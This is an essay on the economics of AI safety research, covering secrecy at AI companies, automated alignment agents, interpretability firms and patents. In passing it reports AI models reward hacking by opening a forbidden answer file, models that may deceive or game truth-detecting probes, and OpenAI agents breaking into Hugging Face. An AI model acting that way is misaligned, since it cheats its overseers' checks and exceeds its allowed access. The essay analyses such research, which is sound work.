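In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. One researcher said they could not imagine the company now releasing "the transformer papers", which described the network design used in most of today's language models. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) attributes the newspaper's report to seven current and former DeepMind scientists.

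In the earlier example of a finding that stays useful for 36 months, a six-month delay reduced its value by 11 percent. The loss is larger if the finding is never published. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports the researchers' claim that the company held back work showing weaker performance by its own models or weaknesses in OpenAI's. Neither the embargo nor these examples concern alignment specifically, but alignment research often consists of finding flaws in a model.

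A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *On closed-door AI safety research*, gathered accounts from current and former staff at the three leading companies. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, had written that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, disagreed in part. He thought the company published most of its research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Both could be right. For example, if OpenAI had 200 projects on practical problems such as hate speech and fraud and 50 on existential risk, and published 40 of each, it would have published most of its work on existential risk but less than a third of its safety work overall.

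Gao added that he may be unusually willing to ignore pushback. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, said he had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher there said that approval took more and more steps, and that it was much harder to publish on a problem without offering a solution. Another former employee said the superalignment team was mostly free to publish. He or she added that breakthroughs tend to spread informally, which would help companies in the same city more than those abroad.

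A prominent Anthropic staff member said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another researcher there more recently described colleagues as "generally very free to publish things", but said teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. The post relies on a handful of people its author could reach, and some of them described conditions that may have changed since.

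Nobody outside the AI companies can count their unpublished work, even by questioning them directly, so the share of safety research that stays secret is unknown. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a staff member at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described the organisation's study of loss-of-control risk at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to justify each question by its connection to misalignment, so it could not ask the companies to describe their training in detail. A friend compared the exercise to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the occupants whether they know of any unlocked doors. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they liked.

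### Why a company might hold safety research back

*On closed-door AI safety research* lists several commercial motives:

- A company may want to be the only one that corporate customers regard as safe.
- Safety work can make a model more useful. A way to stop models from cheating on tasks is an example.
- If governments tighten the rules, a company that can already comply will gain customers while its rivals catch up.
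- Publishing may win more praise later, when the public cares more about safety.
- Rivals may use a safety finding only to make their models more capable.
- A method may cost too much to use, and publishing it would invite criticism of the company for not using it.
- Publishing an unsolved problem is bad publicity.

The post also gives more ordinary explanations. Good papers take time, companies put internal use first, and a long series of small engineering improvements may not seem worth writing up. Some secrecy may be justified, because instructions for defeating a released model's safeguards help attackers, early results can cause false alarms, and a future model trained on papers about misbehaving AI might learn to misbehave.

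Publishing a security fix can help attackers before the fix reaches users. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes in *Open-weight models* an October 2026 test in which the model GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A description of a flaw in a widely used AI model could similarly help attackers until every developer had corrected it.

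The post expresses confidence that companies keep some safety research internal, but much less about why, and it suggests that ordinary explanations likely account for most of it. It also gives counterarguments to some of the commercial explanations: publishing builds a reputation, and a company that waits for public opinion to change may find that someone else has published the result first. Its main evidence from another industry is interviews with people who work on self-driving cars, an industry where customers can see the failures.

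A lack of time can cause the same loss as deliberate secrecy. Suppose writing up a small improvement would take a researcher 160 hours, which at $150 an hour would cost the company $24,000. If rivals would gain $200,000 from the paper and the company only $10,000 in reputation, the company won't publish it, even though it has no wish to hide the finding. This is Arrow's problem again, because the company would bear the whole cost of publishing and get only a small part of the benefit. A modest payment or a less demanding format than a full paper could fix it, though a company that hopes to be the only safe supplier would turn the payment down.

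Some commercial motives for secrecy also lead to more harm than others. Hiding a method that is too expensive for anyone to use does little harm until it gets cheaper, but when a company hides a serious problem that all models share, every rival remains exposed to it.

### How long a lead lasts

Capabilities secrets are profitable for as long as rivals cannot match them. The best public evidence of how long that takes comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI measures how long the best open model takes to match the best closed one on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) makes a similar comparison with another index.

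| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | Time for one open model, GLM-5.2, to match GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
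| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

Open models used to lag further behind closed ones. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first capable open model that reasons at length before answering, came four months after OpenAI's o1-preview but did not fully match it.

If every capabilities finding reached rivals after four months, secrecy would waste about 7 percent of the finding's value over 36 months. A seven-month lag would waste 13 percent, and the one-year lag that Levin and colleagues' survey found common for unpatented processes would waste 22 percent. By these figures, society loses little to secrecy in capabilities research, mainly because rivals soon learn the findings.

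Secrecy can be profitable even when rivals catch up quickly. A company that makes one discovery a month and keeps each one exclusive for four months has four methods that its rivals lack. It keeps this lead as long as it keeps making discoveries.

A rival's sales may also catch up more slowly than its test scores. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, which is probably an exaggeration. They think that by August 2026 GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. If they are right, open models' test scores overstated how much they competed for paid work in early 2025, but the gap between open and closed models now matters for that work.

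The leading closed developers are even closer to each other. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.3 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later with 156.6. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Each company may know things the others don't, but none had a clear overall lead that month.

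### Methods or computing power

An open model may trail the leader because its developer doesn't know the leader's methods, or because it has fewer chips. Only the lag caused by not knowing the methods measures how long a secret lasts. If the leader's extra computing power accounts for three months of a four-month lag, methods account for the remaining month, and secrecy wastes only about 2 percent of a method's value.

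Epoch AI's estimates suggest that a developer can build a strong model with relatively little computing power. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148.2 after a training run of about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. Grok 4, a closed model that xAI had released six and a half months earlier, scored 147.4 after about 5 × 10²⁶, or 86 times as many. Kimi K2.5 also used less than a third of the estimated training computation of the original GPT-4, from March 2023, and scored 22 points higher. Better methods and data must explain most of that improvement.

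This is good evidence that useful methods spread or that rivals find their own, but it doesn't measure how fast that happens. Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 figure speculative. xAI may have used its chips inefficiently, in which case the comparison makes computing power look less important than it is. The figures also leave out the experiments a company runs before the final training run, and companies with more chips can run more of them.

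Rivals can catch up without learning a developer's secret methods. In distillation, a rival trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which transfers some of the stronger model's ability. A developer that sells access to its model therefore lets rivals copy part of what its secret methods achieved. An Epoch AI newsletter from April 2026 considers distillation and talent as ways for Chinese and open-model companies to compete. Distillation could also copy some of the good behaviour that an alignment method produced, but the rival would have little assurance about how its model behaves in situations that the copied answers don't cover.

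The lag is a poor guide to how long any single finding stays secret, for two reasons. It is measured from the leading company's release of a model, so if the company used the model internally for three months beforehand, its real lead was three months longer. A rival can also reach the same score with a different method. The leader's method may then stay secret for years, although society loses less because a substitute exists.

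None of these indices measures alignment, so nobody can tell from them how quickly an alignment method reaches rivals.

### What it costs to redo a finding

Hiding a method achieves little if an AI agent can rediscover it in a day. Anthropic has measured this for alignment research in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which first appeared under the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

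For each fault, the agents worked like this:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five others each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor checked the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, and the agents posted their findings to a shared forum.

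They repeated steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours. Each method's score combined the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed on each test. A method that made no progress on one of the tests scored zero overall. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven faults. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to find a method that beat the best human idea.

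The agents cost about $4 an hour each, against $150 for a researcher. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips. The comparison favors the agents, because their result was the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. The cost figure is still useful here, because a rival that wants to redo a finding can also make 150 attempts.

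In an early test on a larger scale, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already been trained on some alignment data. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

Other automated studies support the same conclusion. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents work on the open problem of how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. According to the summary *Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap in five days for $18,000, while two human experts closed 23 percent in seven days. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe another agent that reduces sycophancy and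 political bias with little human work. All three teams released their code, and Anthropic invites others to use the August software to align their own models.

Suppose two rivals each spend two days and $1,000 rediscovering a method that stays useful for 36 months. Secrecy then wastes about a tenth of 1 percent of the method's value, plus $2,000 of duplicated work. If rediscovery were fast and cheap enough, secrecy would therefore do almost no harm, whether the finding concerned alignment or capabilities.

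Cheap rediscovery reduces the loss from secrecy only if rivals look for the method. If each rival has only a 50% chance of ever searching, the expected loss is about a third of the method's value, however little the search would cost. Because rivals search hardest for findings that make money, they are more likely to look for a cost saving than for an alignment method, and they may decline to use an alignment method that slows their product. Cheap rediscovery could therefore reduce the loss from secret capabilities findings much more than the loss from secret alignment findings, widening the gap between the two losses.

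The agents also depended on published knowledge. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. Removing the shared forum lowered the share from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact sizes mean little. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods were based on the same published idea. If companies stopped publishing alignment research, their rivals' agents would have less to build on, and redoing a finding would probably get more expensive.

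The agents could work only on faults that someone already knew how to measure, so keeping a test secret does more damage than keeping a fix secret. If a company discovers that a certain kind of model deceives its users in one unusual situation, and publishes a test for it but no remedy, rivals can set agents to work on a remedy the same day, which they could not do without the test. Yet the former OpenAI policy researcher found problems without solutions the hardest to publish.

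Harder alignment problems may have no reliable test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes vague tasks that people cannot easily check, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that nobody notices. A rival that cheaply reproduced such a finding might trust a faulty version and then train a more powerful model. Chen and colleagues add that some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make each attempt slow. They expect progress on such faults to be slower than in capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. Rediscovering findings about these faults could remain expensive long after agents have made better training recipes cheap to copy.

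## Which kinds of safety knowledge a company can profit from

A company that stops its chatbot from inventing refund policies can win customers from a rival whose chatbot still invents them. A company that works out how to control a kind of AI system nobody has built yet has nothing to sell. Both have done safety research, so whether safety research pays depends on the kind. Four questions help to sort the kinds:

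1. Do customers notice the benefit? They pay only for improvements that they, or somebody they trust, can see.
2. Does the finding also raise capabilities? If it makes a model more useful, it earns money even from customers who never think about safety.
3. Can a rival copy it from the product or the paper? The easier it is to copy, the shorter the owner's lead time.
4. Does its value depend on rivals using it? A company cannot charge its own customers much for a benefit that arises only when other companies change their models.

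### Human feedback and its descendants

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as alignment research. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, thought that the simplest plausible way to align a model was to have people judge what it did and train it towards whatever they judged well. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that human judgements were too expensive for this to work. RLHF gets round the expense in three steps:

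1. People compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one.
2. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer.
3. The first model trains on the second model's scores, which cost almost nothing, so it can practise on far more answers than people could read.

Geoffrey Irving started a larger OpenAI team to work on language models in 2018. The team finished its first RLHF project in 2019, and Christiano later took it over. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF and released it in November 2022. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later.

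People disagreed at the time about how much of this success came from RLHF. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), written about two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano judged that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that training a model to imitate good example answers worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT had impressed people mainly because OpenAI had made it easy to use. Several commenters disagreed. One called the first version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, apparently trained without RLHF, economically unviable, but this was partly guesswork about Microsoft's methods. Comparisons between OpenAI's own models were also inconclusive, because OpenAI may have changed the training data at the same time as the method.

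That argument is now out of date. Companies have kept refining RLHF and still rely on it, which suggests they think it is worth the money. OpenAI earned money from it even though the first paper was public in 2017, because turning the paper into a product took years of further work. Levin and colleagues' survey likewise suggested that copying a rival's process is still expensive.

But customers can reward harmful behavior. Booth explains in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (2026) that RLHF trains models to give answers that get a thumbs-up. This curbed racist and misogynistic replies, but it can also make a model so agreeable that it reinforces a user's delusions. A company profits from this agreeableness as long as users like it.

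Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, replaces many of the human judgements in RLHF with a model's. Anthropic writes a list of principles and has the model criticise and revise its answers using them. A model then compares answers under the same principles, so people don't have to judge which are harmful. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from December 2024, trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout cites both as refinements of RLHF.

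The company saves money on human ratings, but its lasting advantage is probably small because rivals can copy either method from the paper. Whether customers notice the result depends on the principle. They will notice when a model follows a rule about giving clear and honest answers, but they will notice a rule against helping to make weapons only if the model refuses a harmless request by mistake.

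Scalable oversight is research on how to train a model when people can no longer judge its answers reliably. Christiano worked on RLHF partly as a step toward this problem. Two proposed methods are having two models argue opposite sides while a person decides which is right, and having AI systems help the person check answers. Much of this research could make money. A company that can train a model to write correct programs too long for its graders to read will sell more, and Christiano expected this work to make AI systems more useful.

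Customers are a weaker check here, though, because buyers who cannot judge an answer will also struggle to judge whether it has improved. A buyer will notice if a program crashes next month but may never find out that a model knows something it does not report, so a company that fixed this would have little to show for it. The published work is also easy to reuse. For example, Anthropic released the code for its agents that trained strong models under weaker supervision.

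### Reliability and defences against misuse

Companies can profit most clearly from work on hallucination, for the reasons in Trout's account of everyday failures. Rivals can see a company's hallucination rate fall on public tests without learning how the company reduced it. The fix only has to reach the company's own customers, so its value hardly depends on whether rivals use it.

Businesses that cannot judge reliability themselves can get help from insurers. Trout lists several start-ups, and the established insurers Chubb and Munich Re, that now cover AI products. An insurer that has to pay for a chatbot's mistakes has a reason to check the chatbot first, and buyers can treat its willingness to offer cover as some evidence of quality. Trout, who works for one of these start-ups, thinks it is too early to say whether this makes companies more careful. The policies cover small and medium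 accidents, so they reward reliability but do little to prevent disasters.

Classifiers against misuse are separate, usually smaller models that read an AI system's inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous. A company can earn money from them directly. Alice (2026), a company that sells such protection and tests models for weaknesses, announced in August 2026 that it had raised $140 million and was approaching $100 million in annual recurring revenue. It also said it employed more than 150 researchers and worked with eight of the ten leading AI laboratories. These are the company's own figures. Alice also protects older platforms such as TikTok and Amazon from fraud and extremism, so not all of its revenue comes from AI safety.

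Alice's main asset is a private collection of real attacks, gathered over nearly a decade. A rival could learn from a paper how to train a classifier, but it would still lack the examples to train it on. Publishing the collection might also help attackers see what the classifier would miss, so some of this secrecy protects the public as well as the owner.

A cheaper kind of classifier reads the model's internal signals instead of its text. Researchers train a very small model, called a probe, to recognise the pattern of activity that goes with a particular concept, such as cheating. Anthropic already uses probes to flag trouble before an answer reaches the user, according to Booth. The podcast Latent Space argues that probes make commercial sense because they are a fast, cheap way to check a model's answers without a second large model. Even a company that does not care about safety has a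 reason to use a safety method that lowers its running costs.

The value of a classifier to society depends on whom it protects. If it stops a customer's own data from leaking, the customer benefits whatever other companies do. But if it protects strangers, attackers can switch to another company's model. Suppose 100 criminals try to use one company's model for fraud, its classifier stops them all, and 80 of them then succeed with a rival's model. The classifier has prevented 20 frauds, but it would have prevented all 100 if the rival had used it too, so keeping it secret loses 80 percent of its value.

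### Interpretability as a product

Investors have put a lot of money into interpretability, even though it looks like basic research. The best-known case is Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up that raised $50 million before it was a year old (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). Anthropic was one of the investors, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a safety reason, calling the field one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable (Verdict, *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research*). In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform*).

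According to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, customers use its platform to find out why a model behaves as it does, change the behaviour and monitor the model in use. The company says it halved one model's hallucinations by using interpretability in training. It also found a new class of signs of Alzheimer's disease by studying a biological model made by the company Prima Mente. Its partners include the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation. A hospital or a drug researcher has reasons to buy such tools even if no AI system ever deceives anyone. The funding rounds reflect what investors expect to earn, not sales, and the announcement gives no revenue.

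Goodfire publishes much of what it finds. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), which the company posted in full, describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, along with probes that detect it. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* explains how Goodfire's engineers adapted existing software to record the internal activity of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, in one overnight run. A reader still has to build the tools and hire people who can use them, and many customers would rather pay Goodfire. So the company can give away findings and earn money from related tools and service, much like the manufacturers in Levin and colleagues' survey.

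The company's most discussed finding came from Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that researchers had misread the evidence for the standard view, which is that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons and are therefore very hard to read. In a preliminary check of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 percent of the neuron signals he examined had one main function. The blogger thezvi collected the reactions in *I Can See Everything* (2026). Some OpenAI staff called the finding a historic moment, while interpretability researchers were more reserved. thezvi considered the work important but not a sign that anyone would soon solve interpretability, let alone alignment.

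In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Since the finding is public, OpenAI would mostly be buying the people, their tools and whatever they find next. A sale might change who benefits from interpretability research, because an independent supplier earns more by selling to every laboratory, while a laboratory that owned the supplier might keep the next finding for itself. The report does not indicate what OpenAI would do.

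Interpretability is less profitable when its purpose is to catch a model that hides its intentions. Booth describes a way to use probes during training, which Goodfire presented in the same month. The researchers gave models mathematical puzzles and a file of answers that they were told not to open. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, so the models learned to look in the file almost every time. Goodfire says that using a probe to penalise cheating sharply reduced it, but the company has so far tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

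Customers can see that a model cheats less, but not why. A commenter on Christiano's post raised the concern that a model trained against a truth-detecting probe may learn to score well on the probe without becoming more truthful. Ruling this out would be valuable, but the company's product would look the same to customers.

### Tests, theory and bad news

Companies pay for safety evaluations. Gray Swan (2026), which grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, raised $40 million in May 2026. It said 11 recent system cards, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, cited its evaluations. System cards are the safety documents that developers publish with new models. Gray Swan also has business customers who want to know whether attackers could trick their AI agents into leaking data.

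Most of this is security testing, where the buyer suffers if the test misses something. Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, benefit the developer much less, because good results win few customers and bad ones can delay the product. Rivals can also reuse a published test for free. Any test that matters is relevant to every strong model, so most of its value comes from use by other developers. The developer mainly gains compliance with the law and its own safety policy, and perhaps the trust of governments.

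Theory about systems that nobody has built has no customers yet. It may apply to many designs and companies, which adds to its public value but makes it harder for any one company to profit from it. Some of it could lead to products. Dina reported in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (November 2026) that Sequent, a London start-up, had raised $2.2 million for a tool that searches for mathematical proofs that software obeys its safety rules. A bank or a carmaker can write down such a rule for ordinary software, for example that a program never sends a payment twice. Nobody knows how to write an equally precise rule saying that a very capable model does not deceive people. Trout reports that many experts want AI systems with guarantees of that kind, and that these would need scientific breakthroughs. Every rival would be free to use a proof once it was published.

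Negative results are also hard to sell. Suppose ten laboratories each plan to spend $1 million on the same idea, and the first finds that it does not work. Publishing this saves the other nine $9 million in total. The first laboratory gets none of that money and loses a small advantage, because its rivals stop wasting theirs. Similarly, if Cammarata's correction is right, it saves other researchers from building tools for a problem that is less serious than they thought.

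Reports of a company's own accidents can hurt it even more. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published an account of the incident, and in September Goodfire opened its work on detecting cheating with that example. Other companies and the public could learn from OpenAI's failure, while OpenAI took most of the embarrassment. Alice, by contrast, sells protection based on its records of other people's attacks, much as the self-driving car companies treat crash records as an asset. A company can profit from incident data if customers want protection from the same kinds of incidents and the data do not make the company look careless.

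### The order from most to least appropriable

| Kind of knowledge | Do customers notice? | Does it raise capabilities? | Can rivals copy it? | Does its value depend on rivals using it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and fewer hallucinations | Yes | Yes | Slowly, since the method stays hidden | Hardly |
| Classifiers against misuse | Businesses do | Hardly, though some cut running costs | The method yes, the attack data no | Only where strangers are the victims |
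| RLHF | Yes | Yes, it makes models more useful | The basic method yes, later refinements more slowly | Little, for everyday behaviour |
| Training on written principles | Depends on the principle | Somewhat | Yes, if published | Depends on the principle |
| Interpretability | Yes for debugging and science, no for hidden intentions | Sometimes | Papers yes, tools and staff no | Mostly for hidden intentions |
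| Scalable oversight | Only if errors come to light | Often | Yes, if published | A lot, for models that might deceive |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Rarely | Hardly | Yes, if published | Yes |
| Theory about future systems | No | Not yet | Yes, if published | Yes |
| Negative results and a company's own incidents | No, or they think worse of the company | They save research time | Yes, if published | Almost entirely |

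The order is a judgement about who can earn money from the knowledge, not about how good the research is. The middle rows could easily change places. Several rows combine uses that belong far apart in the order. For example, interpretability for fixing hallucinations should be near the top and interpretability for finding a hidden goal near the bottom, even if the same team does both with the same tools.

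One survey result weakly supports this order. AI Impacts asked two groups of researchers how much priority safety research should have, and listed biased decisions by AI among the examples for only one group. About the same share of each group wanted safety research to have more or much more priority, but fewer chose "much more" when the examples included bias. Trout infers that rare disasters are more neglected than bias, but the respondents may consider bias less important.

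The table's order also helps show where secrecy does harm. Companies have a commercial reason to hide the knowledge near the top, but customers still get much of its value. Secrecy would destroy nearly all the value of the knowledge near the bottom, but companies have little commercial reason to hide it. The exceptions are bad test results and a company's own incidents, which it may want to hide because they can hurt its reputation. For theory and most negative results, a bigger problem than secrecy is that few companies fund the work or bother to write it up.

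### Whether profitable methods speed up capabilities

The methods at the top of the table make AI systems more useful, so publishing them may bring dangerous systems sooner. RLHF is the usual example. A commenter on Christiano's post estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mostly because of RLHF. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which would make the increase 2 to 5 percent.

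Christiano accepted that figure for ChatGPT as a whole, and guessed that it could bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. He put the total at one to four weeks after counting other effects of the release. The commenter thought the extra money would speed up progress three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building very capable systems. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives 3 to 10 weeks, though nobody measured any of these quantities.

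Christiano also thought that alignment researchers cause only a small part of capabilities progress, because there are few of them and they are not trying to speed it up. He thought companies would have developed RLHF eventually. A commenter replied that, if so, Christiano's own work had achieved nothing either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. This applies to harm as well as benefit, so starting early on a method that others would soon have found does a little good and a little harm.

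Whether publication is worthwhile therefore depends on how much the method reduces danger. In the earlier example of three laboratories, sharing a method that halves each laboratory's risk raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 77 percent to 86. If sharing also speeds up the race, it is still better than secrecy unless it raises the danger at every laboratory by more than 67 percent. But if the method only cuts the risk from 10 percent to 9.5, sharing becomes worse than secrecy once it raises the danger by 3.5 percent. Sharing a method that mostly makes a chatbot more pleasant could plausibly be worse than keeping it secret, while sharing one that catches deception would probably be better.

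This calculation leaves out the danger that a partial fix could make an unsafe product good enough to sell. A company won't release a household robot that injures people every week. If safety research removes the frequent injuries but leaves a rare and disastrous fault, the company may release the robot and sell millions. The same could happen with AI systems that behave well in everyday use. Research that reveals the rare fault would not have this effect, but it is the kind customers are least likely to pay for.

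Some people who worry about AI risk think alignment researchers should publish almost nothing, because nearly everything they learn helps somebody build stronger systems. Others often reply that ideas which help capabilities a lot are hard to find, and that an idea is worth little until somebody shows that it works. This reply is strongest for tests, monitors and theory, which few capabilities researchers want. It does not apply to methods like RLHF, where researchers showed that the method worked and that customers liked the result.

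### Whether unprofitable research is less useful

Some safety research may lack buyers simply because it does not help much. Customers pay for reliability because it solves a problem they have, while theory about future systems may describe systems that nobody builds. Christiano held a version of this view. He thought that a lot of older alignment work dealt with problems that RLHF solves anyway, and that it is hard to make progress on difficult problems before trying basic solutions on real ones. He also expected most effective safety work to come once researchers could study systems much closer to being dangerous. If he was right, society loses less than it seems when companies neglect early theory.

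Gan argues for early safety research on the assumption that knowledge never goes out of date, but Christiano's argument gives reason to doubt this for theory.

Low sales are good evidence of low value only when the people who would benefit also decide whether to buy. Patients benefit most from a better drug, so a drug that no doctor or patient wants is probably bad. A test for dangerous capabilities mostly protects people who are not customers of the company that runs it, so it would bring the company few sales even if it were excellent.

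A better indicator is whether someone who would bear the losses would pay for the research. Trout expects that insurers who had to cover AI catastrophes would fund tests of dangerous capabilities, methods for controlling untrustworthy AI agents and possibly interpretability. He does not expect them to fund speculative new ways of building AI systems that have no bearing on their policyholders' products. His prediction suggests that the market undervalues evaluations. It does not settle how valuable theory is, because insurers also ignore benefits that come after their policies end.

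Research that is less useful on average can still be a better use of a donor's money. Suppose a project to make current chatbots more honest has a 50 percent chance of success, but a company has a 90 percent chance of getting the same result without the donor. The donor's money then makes the result only 5 percentage points more likely. Funding a theoretical project that has a 10 percent chance of success, and that nobody else would pay for, adds 10 points. If the two results are equally valuable, the donor should choose the theoretical project. The argument fails for projects with hardly any chance of success, because a 1 in 1,000 chance adds at most a tenth of a point, however neglected the project is.

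## Whether exclusive rights would raise private investment in alignment research

Alignment methods that prevent rare disasters earn their owners little, partly because customers don't notice the benefit and partly because rivals can use a published method without paying. The law can address the second problem by granting an exclusive right, which lets the owner stop others from using an invention or charge them for it. For a technical method, this right is usually a patent, and the inventor has to publish how the invention works to get one.

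### What a patent would change

A patent lets a company publish a method and still charge every rival that uses it, which neither secrecy nor free publication allows. It also solves Arrow's disclosure paradox, in which a buyer can't judge an idea's value without seeing it but has no reason to pay after seeing it.

Whether exclusive rights lead to more research depends on what rivals would pay. Suppose an alignment method would cost $30 million to develop and is worth $12 million to the inventor's own business, and four rivals would each pay $3 million to use it. With a patent, the inventor can expect $12 million from its own use and $12 million in fees. That is $6 million less than the development cost, so nobody develops the method.

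Now suppose a government requires every developer to pass a safety test that the method would satisfy, and the cheapest other way to pass costs $8 million. Each rival will then pay up to $8 million for a licence. The inventor can expect $44 million, so it develops the method.

| | Rivals can copy for free | Inventor has a patent |
|---|---|---|
| No safety rule | $12 million | $24 million |
| Safety rule | $12 million | $44 million |

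Only the patent and the rule together bring in more than $30 million. Jaffe and colleagues make a similar argument about pollution, where one policy creates the demand and another protects the inventor. The rule has to require a result, because if it required the patented method, each rival would have to buy a licence or stop selling, and the inventor could charge far more than $8 million.

A patent matters more to a company that has no AI models of its own, because it earns nothing from using the method. Under the rule, it could charge each of the five developers $8 million, or $40 million in total. Without a patent, it would have to make its money from tools and service, as Goodfire does.

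### Fees that keep laboratories out

Much of the method's benefit depends on rivals adopting it, and a fee discourages adoption. Suppose there is no safety rule and the four rivals would pay up to $5 million, $4 million, $2 million and $1 million. Together they still value the method at $12 million, but an inventor that must charge everyone the same price cannot collect all of it. It earns the most, $8 million, by charging $4 million, which only two rivals would pay.

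Suppose each of the five laboratories has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the method halves that chance. If all five adopt it, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises by 18.3 percentage points. If two refuse to pay the fee and only the inventor and two rivals adopt it, the chance rises by 10.4 points, so the fee wastes 43 percent of the method's value. Secrecy, which leaves the inventor as the only user, would waste 82 percent. The patent is therefore much better than secrecy but much worse than free publication. The loss from the fee would be greater if the two laboratories that refuse to pay were the most careless, which seems likely, since they care least about the method.

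An inventor that took the danger seriously would charge less. Suppose the inventor is worth $100 billion and thinks each laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would destroy the inventor too. Each rival that adopts the method then reduces the inventor's expected loss by $5 million, which is more than the fee. The inventor's best fee is $1 million, at which all four rivals adopt. If it thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000, its best fee is $4 million, at which only two adopt. So a patent discourages adoption most when its owner doubts that the method is needed.

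The fee matters less under the safety rule because a laboratory that doesn't want to pay must pass the test some other way. Society loses little if that way works equally well.

### Patents and the direction of invention

The example assumes that companies respond to the prospect of licence fees. The historical evidence for this is weaker than one might expect.

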